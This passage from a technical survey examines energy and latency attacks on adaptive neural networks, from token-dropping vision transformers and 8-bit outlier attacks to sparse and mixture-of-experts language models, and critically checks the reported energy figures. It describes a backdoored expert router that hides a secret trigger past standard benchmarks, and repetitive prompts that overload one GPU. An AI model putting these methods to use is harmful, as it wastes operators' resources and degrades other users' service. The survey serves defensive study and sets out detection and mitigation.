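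Against ATS, the attack makes the token scores more equal. Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. ATS lays these scores end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the tokens at four evenly spaced points, 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. The first three points fall on the first token, so ATS keeps only two tokens. If every score were 0.25, each point would fall on a different token and ATS would keep all four.

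The table shows the results for DeiT-S on ImageNet photographs, in GFLOPs per image. The full network uses 4.6.

| Method | Ordinary images | Attacked images | Increase | Share of the saving lost | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATS | 3.09 | 4.20 | 36% | 74% | 49% |
| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.27 | 45% | 43% | 104% |
| A-ViT | 3.57 | 4.60 | 29% | 100% | 29% |

The attack eliminates 74% of the saving in operations from ATS. The paper's introduction wrongly gives this figure as the increase in ATS's operations. Accuracy fell by no more than 1.1 percentage points.

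A-ViT was the easiest target, probably because it calculates each halting score from a single number in the token. AdaViT lost the smallest share of its computational savings because it uses no tokens in blocks 4, 10 and 12 on ordinary images, and the attack could not reactivate those blocks.

An image that leaves fewer activations at zero doesn't necessarily make the model keep more tokens. When Yehezkel and colleagues tested sponge examples, which maximise the size of activations, ATS used 3.06 GFLOPs and A-ViT 3.27, slightly less than on ordinary photographs. Images made for one token-dropping method usually had little effect on the others. An attacker who doesn't know which method the victim uses can optimise against all three at once, which raised the computation to 3.83 GFLOPs on ATS, 3.16 on AdaViT and 4.52 on A-ViT.

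### One patch for every picture

In *SlowFormer*, Navaneet, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024) optimised a single patch that works on any image. The patch is 64 by 64 pixels and covers 8% of the image. For A-ViT and AdaViT, they trained it by reversing the sign of the penalty that had taught the network to drop tokens. For ATS, they trained it to spread the class token's attention evenly.

*Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) compares the patch with changes made for each image, on networks of the same size. The patch removed 60% of the saving on ATS, 40% on AdaViT and practically all of it on A-ViT, so it was nearly as effective as the per-image changes. The two attacks differed in their effect on accuracy, which the patch reduced from 77–79% to at most 2.3%.

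Most of that loss of accuracy is avoidable, at least on A-ViT. When the attack's objective included an extra term for accuracy, a patch made for a smaller network removed 92% of the saving, and accuracy fell from 71.4% to 68.5%. Without that term, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, 2% of the image, removed 90% of the saving.

An attack can remove less than half of the saving and still multiply the amount of computation. On the small images of CIFAR-10, A-ViT had cut the network's computation from 1.26 to 0.11 GFLOPs. The patch raised it to 0.58 GFLOPs, which removed 41% of the saving but increased the computation more than fivefold.

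Navaneet and colleagues argue that a patch is more practical than altering every pixel, because the attacker doesn't have to intercept the image between the camera and the processor. However, they tested the patch by pasting it into image files, and they didn't measure power. They suggest that an attack could add 20 watts to a delivery robot that draws about 100, assuming it carries two computing cards of almost 20 watts each. The cards' combined consumption would have to double from 20 to 40 watts, but operations on ImageNet rose by only 19% to 45%.

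### From dropped tokens to joules

Dropping a token saves energy only if the program removes it from the computation. In the versions of AdaViT and A-ViT that Yehezkel and colleagues tested, the program sets dropped tokens to zero but leaves them in the matrix, so the GPU still multiplies them. The GFLOPs for these methods are calculations of what a program that removed the tokens could save. The attack hardly changed the measured energy because dropping tokens had not saved any.

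ATS does make the matrices smaller. The next table gives measurements for DeiT-S on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a gaming GPU. The largest permitted change to a colour value is in brackets.

| Images | GFLOPs | Energy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with ATS | 3.09 | 2,663 mJ | 12.2–12.8 ms |
| Attacked (8 levels) | 3.90 | 2,996 mJ | 12.9 ms |
| Attacked (16 levels) | 4.20 | 4,595 mJ | 13.8 ms |
| Attacked (32 levels) | 4.42 | 3,339 mJ | 13.5 ms |
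| Ordinary, without ATS | 4.60 | 3,020 mJ | 10.9 ms |

The main result, in the third row, is an energy increase of about 73%. This is hard to believe because the stronger attack in the next row used more operations but 27% less energy. Measurements on the smaller DeiT-Tiny are also suspect, because random noise in the image raised energy by 53% but operations by only about 7%. The other two attacks on DeiT-S suggest an increase of 13% to 25%. Goyal and colleagues repeat only the largest figure.

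ATS made this network slower even without an attack, because choosing the tokens takes time. It saved about 12% of the energy on ordinary images, but under the strongest attack the network used 11% more energy than it did without ATS. Gu and colleagues similarly warn that a sustained attack can make conditionally computed networks in general use more energy than the fixed networks they replaced. An operator under such an attack would do better to switch the gates off.

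### Skipped layers and channels

Some convolutional networks skip layers (dynamic depth), and others skip channels within a layer (dynamic width). *ILFO* (Haque, Chauhan and colleagues, 2020) was the first attack on the energy use of these adaptive networks. It finds a small change to each image that opens the gates controlling what is skipped, and in the paper's tests it restored up to 100% of the skipped operations.

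Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *GradAuto*, extended the idea to channels. Their search keeps the altered image close to the original while minimising

L_C = Σ_l λ_l · max(τ − G_l, 0)

where λ_l is layer l's share of the full network's operations. A closed gate adds to the loss in proportion to how far its score is below the threshold, and an open gate adds nothing. For channels, each channel has its own gate and its own λ.

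The GradAuto paper gives two reasons why a plain gradient search stalls. The gradient jumps when a gate opens, because a new layer joins the calculation, and opening one gate can push another back below its threshold. GradAuto handles the jumps by scaling the gradient to a fixed length. It then removes any part of the gradient that would lower the scores of gates already open.

The next table shows the share of skipped operations that each attack restored on ImageNet. The ceilings and the increases in brackets follow from how much each network saves.

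| Network | Operations saved without attack | Largest possible increase | ILFO | GradAuto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet (layers) | 15% | 18% | 81% (+14%) | 100% (+18%) |
| SkipNet with further training to skip more | 30% | 43% | 47% (+20%) | 89% (+38%) |
| ManiDP (channels) | 49% | 96% | 86% (+82%) | 100% (+96%) |

An attack that restores every skipped operation can therefore add 18% to one network's operation count and nearly double another's. Pan and colleagues report operation counts rather than energy. For SkipNet, the percentage increases in operations and energy should be fairly close, since skipping a layer avoids both its arithmetic and the need to read its weights. Skipping channels in ManiDP saves energy only if the program leaves them out of the calculation instead of computing them and masking the result.

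Networks with early exits stop once the confidence of an intermediate answer is high enough. *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth* (2021) describes an attack that keeps them running by lowering that confidence.

Haque, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2022) report far larger energy increases, of 2,000%, from black-box attacks on three adaptive networks in *EREBA*. For an attack to raise energy use 21-fold, the original input must have used less than 5% of the energy that the attacked input did. The layer and channel savings in the table are far smaller than this implies, so 2,000% is not a typical increase for networks like these.

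Skimming language models drop unimportant words as a text passes through their layers, much as ATS drops patches. An attack called No-Skim changes a few characters or words so that the model keeps more of the text, reportedly multiplying FLOPs by two to three. An increase that large would require skimming to have saved at least half to two thirds of the operations. Since FLOPs count operations, the increase in joules would again depend on whether the program removes the skipped words from its matrices.

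### Moving work out of cheap arithmetic

An attacker can also raise the cost of each multiplication while leaving the number of multiplications unchanged. Engineers often store numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, because 8-bit arithmetic needs less memory and energy. A few activations in large transformers are too big to round this way without harming accuracy. LLM.int8(), a widely used method, therefore handles them separately:

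1. It arranges a layer's inputs in a matrix with one row per token and one column per feature.
2. It marks every column that contains at least one outlier, usually a value above 6 or below −6.
3. It multiplies the marked columns in 16-bit arithmetic and the rest in 8-bit arithmetic.
4. It converts the 8-bit results back to 16 bits and adds the two parts together.

A single outlier moves its whole column to 16-bit arithmetic, so an attacker could move the entire matrix with one outlier per column. In a vision transformer with 197 tokens and 768 features, that is about 0.5% of the matrix's values. At most, the network would use as much energy as it would running entirely in 16-bit arithmetic, plus the energy needed to sort and convert the columns.

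In *QuantAttack*, Baras, Zolfi and colleagues (2023) tried to create these outliers by making small changes to an image. Their objective takes the four largest values in each column and pushes any below the threshold towards 70, with a second term to keep the class scores the same. They measured the effect on an RTX 3090 using the GPU's own power readings.

| Network | Operations in 16-bit arithmetic | Energy | Time | Memory | Predictions kept |
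|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 16.8× | +6.9% | +8.8% | +17% | 90% |
| DeiT | 5.3× | +5.5% | +9.0% | +29% | 89% |

The percentages are more useful than the energy totals behind them. The ViT total of about 300 joules must cover many images, because using that much energy in the 20 milliseconds listed for one inference would require 15 kilowatts.

The energy increase is small partly because the attack created outliers only in the last three of the 12 blocks, and only in three of the six weight layers in each. Those layers do about 19% of the multiplications by weights, so most of the network stayed in 8-bit arithmetic. Normalisation protected the other layers by scaling their inputs down. Even when Baras and colleagues dropped the limit on visible changes, which turned the picture into noise, energy rose by only 12%. They don't report how much energy the same network uses when run entirely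 in 16-bit arithmetic, so their results don't show what share of the saving the attack removed.

These attacks raised energy use by 2.3% to 9.3% on four other models, including an object detector and a speech recogniser. They were not designed to preserve the models' answers.

The attack can also affect other people's queries. When a service processes several images together, LLM.int8() stacks their tokens in one matrix, and an outlier from one image moves that column to higher precision for all of them. One altered image raised memory use by 11.7% in a batch of two and by 3.5% in a batch of 16. The effect shrinks in larger batches, probably because ordinary images already contribute outliers in many of the same columns.

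## Sparse language models: inactive neurons and expert routing

Language models can also skip parts of the network that a token doesn't need. Some skip individual neurons in their feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Others split each feed-forward layer into many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them per token. An attacker who activates more neurons or experts could undo some of the energy saving. How much depends on the rule that selects them and on how many tokens the server processes together.

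### Why most language models have few exact zeros

In most current language models, a feed-forward layer has three weight matrices, and turns a token's list of numbers x into

y = W_d((W_u x) ⊙ s(W_g x))

Here s is the activation function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. Each neuron has one row in W_g, one row in W_u and one column in W_d. If s outputs zero for a neuron, its row of W_u and column of W_d don't affect the result, so the program can skip both.

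Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, note that the usual choices for the activation function s are GELU and SiLU (a form of Swish), which rarely give exact zeros. SiLU is x / (1 + e^(−x)), so an input of −1 gives −0.27 and an input of −5 gives −0.03.

Engineers can get the zeros back by training the model with ReLU or with its square, which is zero for the same inputs. They can also keep the smooth function and set every value below some threshold to zero. A third method adds a small network, called a predictor, that predicts which neurons will matter before the program computes any of them.

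### How sparse current models are

Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B uses squared ReLU. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that 92.7% of its feed-forward activations were zero on average. Even in the densest of 256 test batches, the share was 91.8%. A much smaller model with the same activation function began training with about 50% zeros and ended with 82%. *CoreInfer* (2024) reports about 80% for the older OPT-30B.

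Training can increase the share of inactive neurons. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU activations, and each token activated an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer. When they added a mild penalty on the size of activations, the average fell below 30, or about 0.5%, and the model did practically as well on standard tasks.

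Models with smooth activation functions can work without many of their small activation values. Szatkowski and colleagues measured the share of activations they could set to zero while keeping 99% of a model's performance, and this share tended to rise with model size.

A model can have many zeros in one part and still save little computation overall. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) put ReLU into a model with 370 million parameters. As a result, 88% of the inputs to the last matrix of each feed-forward layer were zero, but this made only 24% of the model's multiplications unnecessary because the inputs to most other matrices stayed dense.

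### Weights the chip doesn't have to read

After prefill, a language model generates its answer one token at a time. When it does this for a single user, the chip uses each weight it reads from memory for only one multiplication. An inactive neuron therefore saves energy mainly because the chip does not have to read that neuron's weights from memory.

The saving depends on how early the program can identify inactive neurons. If it has to apply all of W_g first, it always reads a third of the layer's weights. With 10% of neurons active, it reads 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1, or 40% of the weights, and an attacker who activated every neuron could increase the reads by a factor of 2.5. A perfect predictor would cut the reads to 10%, and the same attack could then increase them tenfold. These factors apply only to the feed-forward layers.

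Measured savings are much smaller when a GPU processes many tokens together. Cetin and colleagues wrote GPU routines that skip inactive neurons and ran them on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Energy per token fell by 12% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 17%, from 7.85 to 6.51 millijoules, for one with 2 billion. An attack that cancelled the larger saving would raise energy per token by 21%. The increase could be greater, because routines written for sparse data can be slower than ordinary ones when the data are dense.

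The number of active neurons varies widely between tokens, even without an attack. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, fragments of web addresses such as "nih" and "gov" activated the fewest neurons, while words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" were among those that activated the most. The first few tokens of a text also activated far more neurons than later ones. An attacker could therefore activate more neurons by sending many short requests full of informative words. But a few extreme tokens would have little effect, because the speed of these routines depended almost entirely on the average number of active neurons.

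An attacker who controlled training could leave out the penalty on activations. The model would perform about as well but activate roughly 30 times as many neurons, though a buyer who counted the active neurons would notice.

### Thresholds and fixed counts

Whether an input can raise the number of active neurons depends on the selection rule. ReLU and thresholds keep every value above a fixed level, however many there are. A top-k rule keeps the k largest values. Szatkowski and colleagues used a rule that keeps the smallest set of values whose sizes add up to a chosen share of the total. The table shows how many of four neurons each rule keeps.

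| Activations | Threshold of 0.5 | Top two | Smallest set with 80% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Evenly spread activations quadruple the work under two of the rules but leave it unchanged under top-k. With top-k, an attacker can change only which neurons the model uses. This might harm the model's answers but adds no multiplications.

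Richter and colleagues used thresholds instead of top-k for two reasons. Top-k requires the program to sort the activations for every token. If a layer is spread over many cores, all of them must also compare values before any can start multiplying. The model learned a separate threshold for each matrix during training.

No published attack appears to have raised the number of active neurons in a sparse language model. Most of the attacks on activation sparsity in the survey by Gu and colleagues target image classifiers, sensor models and spiking networks. The survey also includes the original sponge examples, but their large effect on language models came mainly from extra tokens.

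### A sparse language model on Loihi 2

Neuromorphic chips could save much more than GPUs from inactive neurons, so an attacker would have more to undo. On Intel's Loihi 2, a zero activation saves reading a row of weights and also saves sending a message to the next core or chip. Richter and colleagues estimate the energy per token, relative to a dense version of the model on the same chips, as

r · (0.8 + 0.2ρ)

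where r is the share of multiplications that remain and ρ is the share of messages between chips that remain. The formula treats the chips' power as roughly constant, so a faster run uses proportionally less energy.

With r at 0.20 and ρ at 0.67, the result is 0.187, which would reduce the energy per generated token from 405 to 75 millijoules. The 405 figure comes from measurements on 24 chips, but the 75 figure is a projection because Richter and colleagues did not run the sparse model on the hardware.

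By the same formula, an input that doubled the remaining multiplications would double the energy, and one that removed every zero would multiply it by 5.4. Prefill may be easier to attack because each chip works on a different token at the same time, so the densest part of the model limits the speed of every chip. An attacker would only need to make that part denser.

### What happens in a batch

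Servers usually generate text for several users at once, and the chip can then leave a neuron's weights in memory only if no token in the batch needs them. Suppose each token needs a share p of the neurons, independently of the others. One token leaves a given neuron unused with probability 1 − p, and all B tokens leave it unused with probability (1 − p)^B. The share of neurons whose weights the chip has to read is therefore

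1 − (1 − p)^B

With p at 0.1 and a batch of eight, this is 57%. Batching still saves energy per token because eight users share the reads, but it removes most of the saving from sparsity. The next table also shows the effect of one hostile token that activates every neuron.

| Tokens in batch | Neurons read, ordinary batch | With one hostile token | Increase in reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10× |
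| 8 | 57% | 100% | 1.76× |
| 32 | 97% | 100% | 1.04× |

This kind of attack would matter most on a phone or laptop that serves one person. On a busy server, other users' tokens already activate most neurons. A more realistic hostile token, which activated 20% of the neurons instead of 10%, would increase reads for a batch of eight by only 8%.

The true share is usually lower than the formula gives, because real tokens are not independent and some neurons are active much more often than others. In *Polar Sparsity* (2025), the early layers of several models stayed sparse enough at practical batch sizes to make skipping worthwhile, and approached full density only in a simulated batch of 10,000.

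### Varied tokens and the experts they need

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a small calculation called the router scores all the experts in a layer for each token and picks the k with the highest scores (a top-k rule). This fixes the number of multiplications per token, but the number of experts the chip has to read can vary because different tokens in a batch may need different ones.

The batch formula applies with p equal to k/N, where k is the number of experts each token uses and N is the total number of experts. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, a batch of 32 tokens needs about 64% of the experts. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, give the example of Qwen3, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token. A batch of 16 tokens should need about 82 experts in each layer, about ten times as many as one token needs.

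The formula assumes that tokens spread evenly over the experts, which *MoESD* (2025) considers reasonable for well-trained models. The formula is only a guide, however, as *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 used 62% of the experts and batches of 64 used 95%. Given 62% for batches of 32, the formula would predict 86% for batches of 64.

Oncescu and colleagues model the time an MoE layer takes as

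b·T + a·B·k

where T is the number of different experts the batch uses, b is the time to fetch one expert's weights, and a is the time to process one token in one expert. In generation, the first term usually dominates, so varied tokens slow the layer down.

They also raise the energy for memory reads. One expert in one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 4.7 million weights of 16 bits each. At 6.5 picojoules per bit, in line with Olgun and colleagues' model of the newest memory, reading it takes about 0.49 millijoules. Over 48 layers, a batch of 16 tokens would use:

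| Experts chosen in each layer | Number read | Energy for expert reads, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Same eight for every token | 8 | 0.19 J |
| Random choice | 82 | 1.9 J |
| Different eight for every token | 128 | 3.0 J |

An attacker who controlled the whole batch could therefore increase these reads by a factor of at most 1.56. An attacker who controlled only one of the 16 tokens could add about 6%, because the router assigns each token at most eight experts.

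Varied text seems to activate more of a model. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), 600 samples from three subject areas activated about as many neurons as 900 samples from one. The share of experts in use also rose with variety, but it was typically above 90% already. In prefill, where the model processes thousands of tokens together, the chip is likely to read nearly every expert whatever the text.

The time for a pass rises less steeply than the number of experts read. *The Limits of Speculation* (2026) measures this in a model that checked several draft tokens per pass. As the number of tokens rose from two to ten, the experts read per layer rose from 12.1 to 29.0, a factor of 2.4, but the median time per pass rose only from 8.98 to 13.35 milliseconds. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) similarly finds that estimates based only on the weights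 read overstate the slowdown, most of all for a model with small experts.

Computers without enough GPU memory for all the experts are more exposed, because they fetch experts over a much slower connection. *Mixture of Lookup Experts* (2025) describes one such set-up, in which a model with 34 experts loaded an average of 1.9 per step for one user and 27.4 for a batch of 32.

A server can reduce the number of experts it fetches by taking the whole batch into account when routing each token. In Oncescu and colleagues' method, each token keeps its few highest-scoring experts and fills its remaining places only with experts that other tokens already need. With 16 tokens, this cut the time spent in MoE layers by 39% on Qwen3-30B and 15% on Qwen3-235B, without a significant loss of accuracy. *BASE* (2026) sets a hard cap on the experts fetched for a batch, which also limits how many extra experts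 an attacker can force the server to fetch. However, a hostile token might then take places that other users' tokens need, and lower the quality of their answers instead.

### Repetitive prompts that overload one GPU

Two attacks from 2026 instead send as many tokens as possible to the same experts. They exploit expert parallelism, in which a service spreads the experts over several GPUs. A layer finishes only when the slowest GPU does, so if one GPU gets most of the tokens, the rest have to wait.

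*RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the first attack, which repeats one token thousands of times. Identical tokens have nearly identical representations inside the model, so the router keeps choosing the same k experts for them. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, and nearly any token works.

If each of D GPUs holds E_d experts, the busiest GPU can get at most

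min(k, E_d) / (k/D)

times its fair share of the work. Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two per token. On eight GPUs, each GPU holds one expert, so the two overloaded experts are on different GPUs and the limit is 4. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight GPUs, all eight chosen experts could be on the same one, which gives a limit of 8. That rarely happens, because the attacker can't choose which experts the repeated token goes to.

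Huang and colleagues measured how much longer users waited for the first token of an answer:

| Model | GPUs | Half the prompts hostile | All prompts hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 1.07× | 1.23× |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 1.61× | 2.48× |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8 | 1.50× | 1.91× |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 | 1.08× | 1.20× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 1.12× | 1.22× |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | 1.53× | 2.15× |

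The often-quoted figure of 3.06× for Mixtral-8x7B comes from a separate test on a commercial service. The average wait was 4.9 times as long for repetitive prompts as for ordinary ones, and 3.06 is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Huang and colleagues could not see how the service arranged its GPUs, so they could not determine from this test how much of the delay came from routing.

### A router with a hidden trigger

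In the other attack, Load Hijack, a malicious publisher releases an MoE model with an altered router. In *Trigger the Straggler*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the router to behave normally until a prompt begins with a secret sequence of tokens, and then to send the tokens that follow to experts on one chosen GPU.

It was not enough to train the router to favour those experts after the trigger, because the router then sent them every token of every prompt. Zhang and colleagues solved this in three stages. They first taught the router to avoid the target experts on ordinary text. They then rewarded it for routing prompts with the trigger differently from prompts without it. Finally, they pulled its choices on ordinary text back towards those of the original router.

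On Mixtral, the two target experts received 94.5% of assignments with the trigger and 23.4% without it, close to the original model's 24.5%. On four GPUs, the trigger increased the 99th-percentile time to first token (the wait that only 1% of requests exceed) by 43% and reduced throughput by 14%.

The attack requires the publisher to know which GPU will hold which experts, and it fails if the operator moves them. It also raised Mixtral's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 9.1 to 12.2 on one collection of web pages. But the model's scores on two standard tests hardly changed, so a buyer who ran only those tests would miss the problem.

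### Does concentrated routing use more energy?

Overloading an expert doesn't reduce sparsity, because each token still uses k experts and needs the same number of multiplications. Memory reads may fall, as in the batch of 16 identical tokens that needed eight experts instead of 82. Any extra energy comes from GPUs that draw power while they wait. In the Load Hijack test, the arithmetic units were busy 50.4% of the time on the overloaded GPU and 31.4% on the comparison GPU, compared with about 45% on both without the trigger.

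Neither paper reports energy, but the slowdowns allow a rough estimate. Suppose background power normally makes up 30% of the energy per token and the rest doesn't change. At 0.86 times the throughput, each token takes 1.16 times as much background energy, which raises the total by about 5%. If eight GPUs took 2.48 times as long to process a batch of repetitive prompts, the same assumption would give an increase of 44%. Fewer memory reads would offset part of the increase, and the true share of background power could be quite different from 30%. An attack that makes the model write much longer answers can waste far more energy.

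### Spreading the load again

Operators can place the experts that attract repeated tokens on different GPUs. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, this reduced the average imbalance by 36.7% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 16 GPUs. It helped little when the model used very few experts per token or the service spread the experts over many GPUs. Some services already move experts according to recent demand, but only about every ten minutes, which gives an attacker time to act between moves.

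Monitoring each GPU's share of the work can reveal an altered router. Zhang and colleagues divided the busiest GPU's load by the average load and set an alarm threshold of 1.3. The ratio was 1.04 for ordinary traffic and 3.78 when every prompt contained the trigger. When only one prompt in ten contained it, the ratio was 1.21, too low to set off the alarm.

After an alarm, the operator can retrain the router without knowing the trigger, using ordinary text and a penalty for uneven loads. On Mixtral this took 2.8 hours and cut the target experts' share of triggered assignments from 94.5% to 24.3%, though the model still predicted text less well than the original. Similar retraining is unlikely to stop repetitive prompts, which work even on models already trained to balance the load.

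## From energy per inference to the footprint of a deployment

The published percentage increase in energy use from an attack usually describes one network on one chip or simulator. An operator's electricity bill also covers host processors, fans, idle capacity and cooling, and an attacker may reach only some of the queries, so the bill rises by a smaller percentage. The size of the difference depends partly on how the researchers obtained their figure.

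### Four ways to obtain an energy figure

| Method | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Operation-count simulator | Arithmetic and memory accesses of one network | Leakage, control circuits, running time, the rest of the machine |
| RAPL counters | Intel processor, often its memory too | GPU, fans, power supply |
| NVML readings | Nvidia GPU board | Host processor, fans, power supply, activity between samples |
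| Wall meter | Everything plugged into it | Which part or program used the energy, the building's cooling |

Most published results on sparsity attacks come from the simulator that Shumailov and colleagues wrote. Its results are deterministic, so it can detect a 0.1% difference in energy, which is far too small for a GPU's power sensor to measure. But it models a hypothetical chip and is too coarse to estimate running time.

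RAPL (Running Average Power Limit) is a set of counters in Intel processors that add up the energy used. According to *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (2026), they update about once a millisecond. An inference of 2 milliseconds spans only about two updates, so a single reading could be wrong by as much as half. The same error is negligible when a thousand inferences are measured in one continuous run. *Strategies to Measure Energy Consumption Using RAPL During Workflow Execution* (2025) adds that RAPL can't separate one processor core from another, so the reading includes whatever else the processor is doing.

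NVML is Nvidia's software interface to the power sensor on its GPUs. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 GPUs and checked some of them against an external meter. On the A100, each reading averages power over 25 milliseconds, but a new reading arrives only every 100 milliseconds, so the readings cover only a quarter of the running time. A 10-millisecond inference can go entirely unmeasured. When they ran nine test programs once each without correcting the readings, the energy figures were wrong by 39% on average and by up to 70%.

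Repetition removes most of this error. Yang and colleagues ran each program 32 times or for at least five seconds, inserted short delays so that the sensor caught different parts of the work, and discarded the start of the run. The average error fell to about 5%. The remaining error comes mainly from component tolerances on the individual card and is nearly proportional to the power. It therefore largely cancels when researchers compare hostile and ordinary inputs on the same card, but not when they compare two cards.

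Temperature can also distort a comparison, because a hot chip leaks more current. *Kareus* (2026) describes letting the GPU cool for five seconds between measurements. Without such a pause, a test that always ran the sponge images second could show an increase in energy use caused only by heat.

A wall meter measures the energy use of the whole machine. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) filmed the display of an inexpensive meter while a workstation ran 50 models, and compared the readings with estimates from CodeCarbon, a package that combines processor and GPU readings. CodeCarbon's estimates were always too low, in some cases by up to about 40%, because they leave out the power supply, cooling and peripherals. The meter can't isolate one inference, so Fischer ran each image model for two minutes and each language model for 15.

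In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a server's two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs drew 55% to 59% of its power. If an attack raised the GPUs' energy use by 10% and nothing else changed, the server would use about 6% more energy. No single correction factor works for every model. When *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) used simple regression to predict total energy from NVML readings, the average error was between 28% and 44%, depending on the model.

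### Why the metrics can't be ranked against one another

The worked example for the ceiling had a chip on which 60% of the dense energy scales with activation density, and an attack that raised the density from 0.45 to 0.70. If 60% of the running time scales in the same way, that one attack produces all these figures:

| Metric | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | 55% | 30% | Falls by a factor of 1.83 |
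| Operations, relative to dense | 0.45 | 0.70 | +56% |
| Energy ratio | 0.67 | 0.82 | +15 percentage points |
| Energy | 0.67 | 0.82 | +22% |
| Energy-delay product | 0.45 | 0.67 | +50% |

An attack can seem more than twice as strong in a paper that reports the energy-delay product (EDP) as in one that reports energy.

The energy ratio also doesn't give the number of joules. Te Lintelo and colleagues prefer it because it allows comparison between large and small models and, they argue, doesn't depend on the energy that the simulator assigns to each operation. But the ratio stays the same only if all those values change by the same factor. If zeros save half the arithmetic energy and a tenth of the memory energy, the ratio is 0.86 when memory makes up 90% of the dense energy and 0.70 when it makes up half.

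FLOPs count arithmetic operations, regardless of how much energy each one uses. Across image models on a single A100, *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (2024) found a very strong correlation between FLOPs and measured energy. But converting FLOPs to joules using the GPU's rated speed and power gave about a third of the true figure on average, and in some cases nearly a fortieth. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) found a positive correlation between FLOPs and energy for models that detect security flaws in code, but none for models that detect duplicated code. An attack's effect on energy also depends on whether the program actually skipped the operations before the attack restored them.

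SynOps leave out static power, which cut the estimated increase for the attacked gesture network from 147% to 12% at real-time speed.

Even two ratios of the same kind can mislead if their baselines differ. Gu and colleagues point out that the fixed mask for spiking networks had its smallest ratio, 1.09, on the gesture network, yet added the most energy there because that network already used the most. They also cite the attack on early exits in *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth*, which raised the average delay to about 11 milliseconds on both data sets tested when a device handed difficult images to the cloud. That was 22 times the usual delay on one data set and 1.5 times on the other.

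### From one query to a whole service

Suppose an attack affects a share s of a service's inferences. In each of them, a share h of the energy goes on the computation that the attack makes more expensive, and the attack multiplies that part by a. An affected inference uses (1 − h) + h·a times its usual energy, so the service as a whole uses

1 + s·h·(a − 1)

times as much as before. The formula assumes that the affected inferences would otherwise have used an average amount.

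This example uses h = 0.6 and a = 1.19, the ceiling for ResNet-50 in Shumailov and colleagues' simulation. If malicious inputs make up 5% of the traffic (s = 0.05), the increase is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.0057, or about 0.6%. If the model is poisoned, s = 1 and the increase is about 11%.

The first case leaves out the energy used to answer the attacker's queries at all. If five malicious queries arrive on top of every 95 ordinary ones, total energy rises by about 5.9%. Five harmless queries would add about 5.3 percentage points of that. The lost sparsity adds only 0.6, so the extra traffic uses about nine times as much energy as the attack on sparsity. The first case's lower figure applies when the attacker alters inputs that other people were going to send anyway.

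For a realistic h, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, give a breakdown for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025:

| Part | Energy per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active AI accelerators | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Host processor and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines kept in reserve | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
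| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | |

If a describes the energy of the whole accelerator, h is 0.58. The energy used for cooling and power conversion tends to grow with the machines' consumption, which would raise the effective h to about 0.63. An attack that lengthens the run also keeps the host processor busy longer, so part of the processor's 25% may belong in h too. If a describes only some layers of the network, h must be smaller.

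With h at 0.58, a poisoned model would increase energy use by 11%, and malicious inputs making up 5% of traffic would increase it by 0.55%. A service that answered 100 million such prompts a day would normally use 24 megawatt-hours a day, to which the poisoned model would add about 2.6 megawatt-hours and the malicious inputs about 0.13. These amounts are hypothetical because Google's breakdown includes h but not a. On accelerators that don't skip zeros, a stays at about 1, so the formula gives almost no increase.

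The relative size of an attack also depends on what the operator counts. Elsworth and colleagues calculated a second figure of 0.10 watt-hours, which covers only the accelerators in Google's most efficient data centres. An attack that added 0.01 watt-hours would be a 10% increase over that figure and a 4% increase over the full one.

### Battery life

For a battery-powered device, the useful quantity is lost running time. Suppose inference uses a share q of the battery's energy, and the device performs a fixed number of inferences per hour, as a camera with a set frame rate does. If the battery normally lasts for a time T, an attack that multiplies the energy of inference by a shortens this to

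T / (1 + q·(a − 1))

The next table applies this to a device that normally lasts ten hours. The last column uses the largest simulated increase from sponge poisoning.

| Share of battery used by inference (q) | Time lost, a = 1.19 | Time lost, a = 1.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 50% | 52 minutes | 2 hours 11 minutes |
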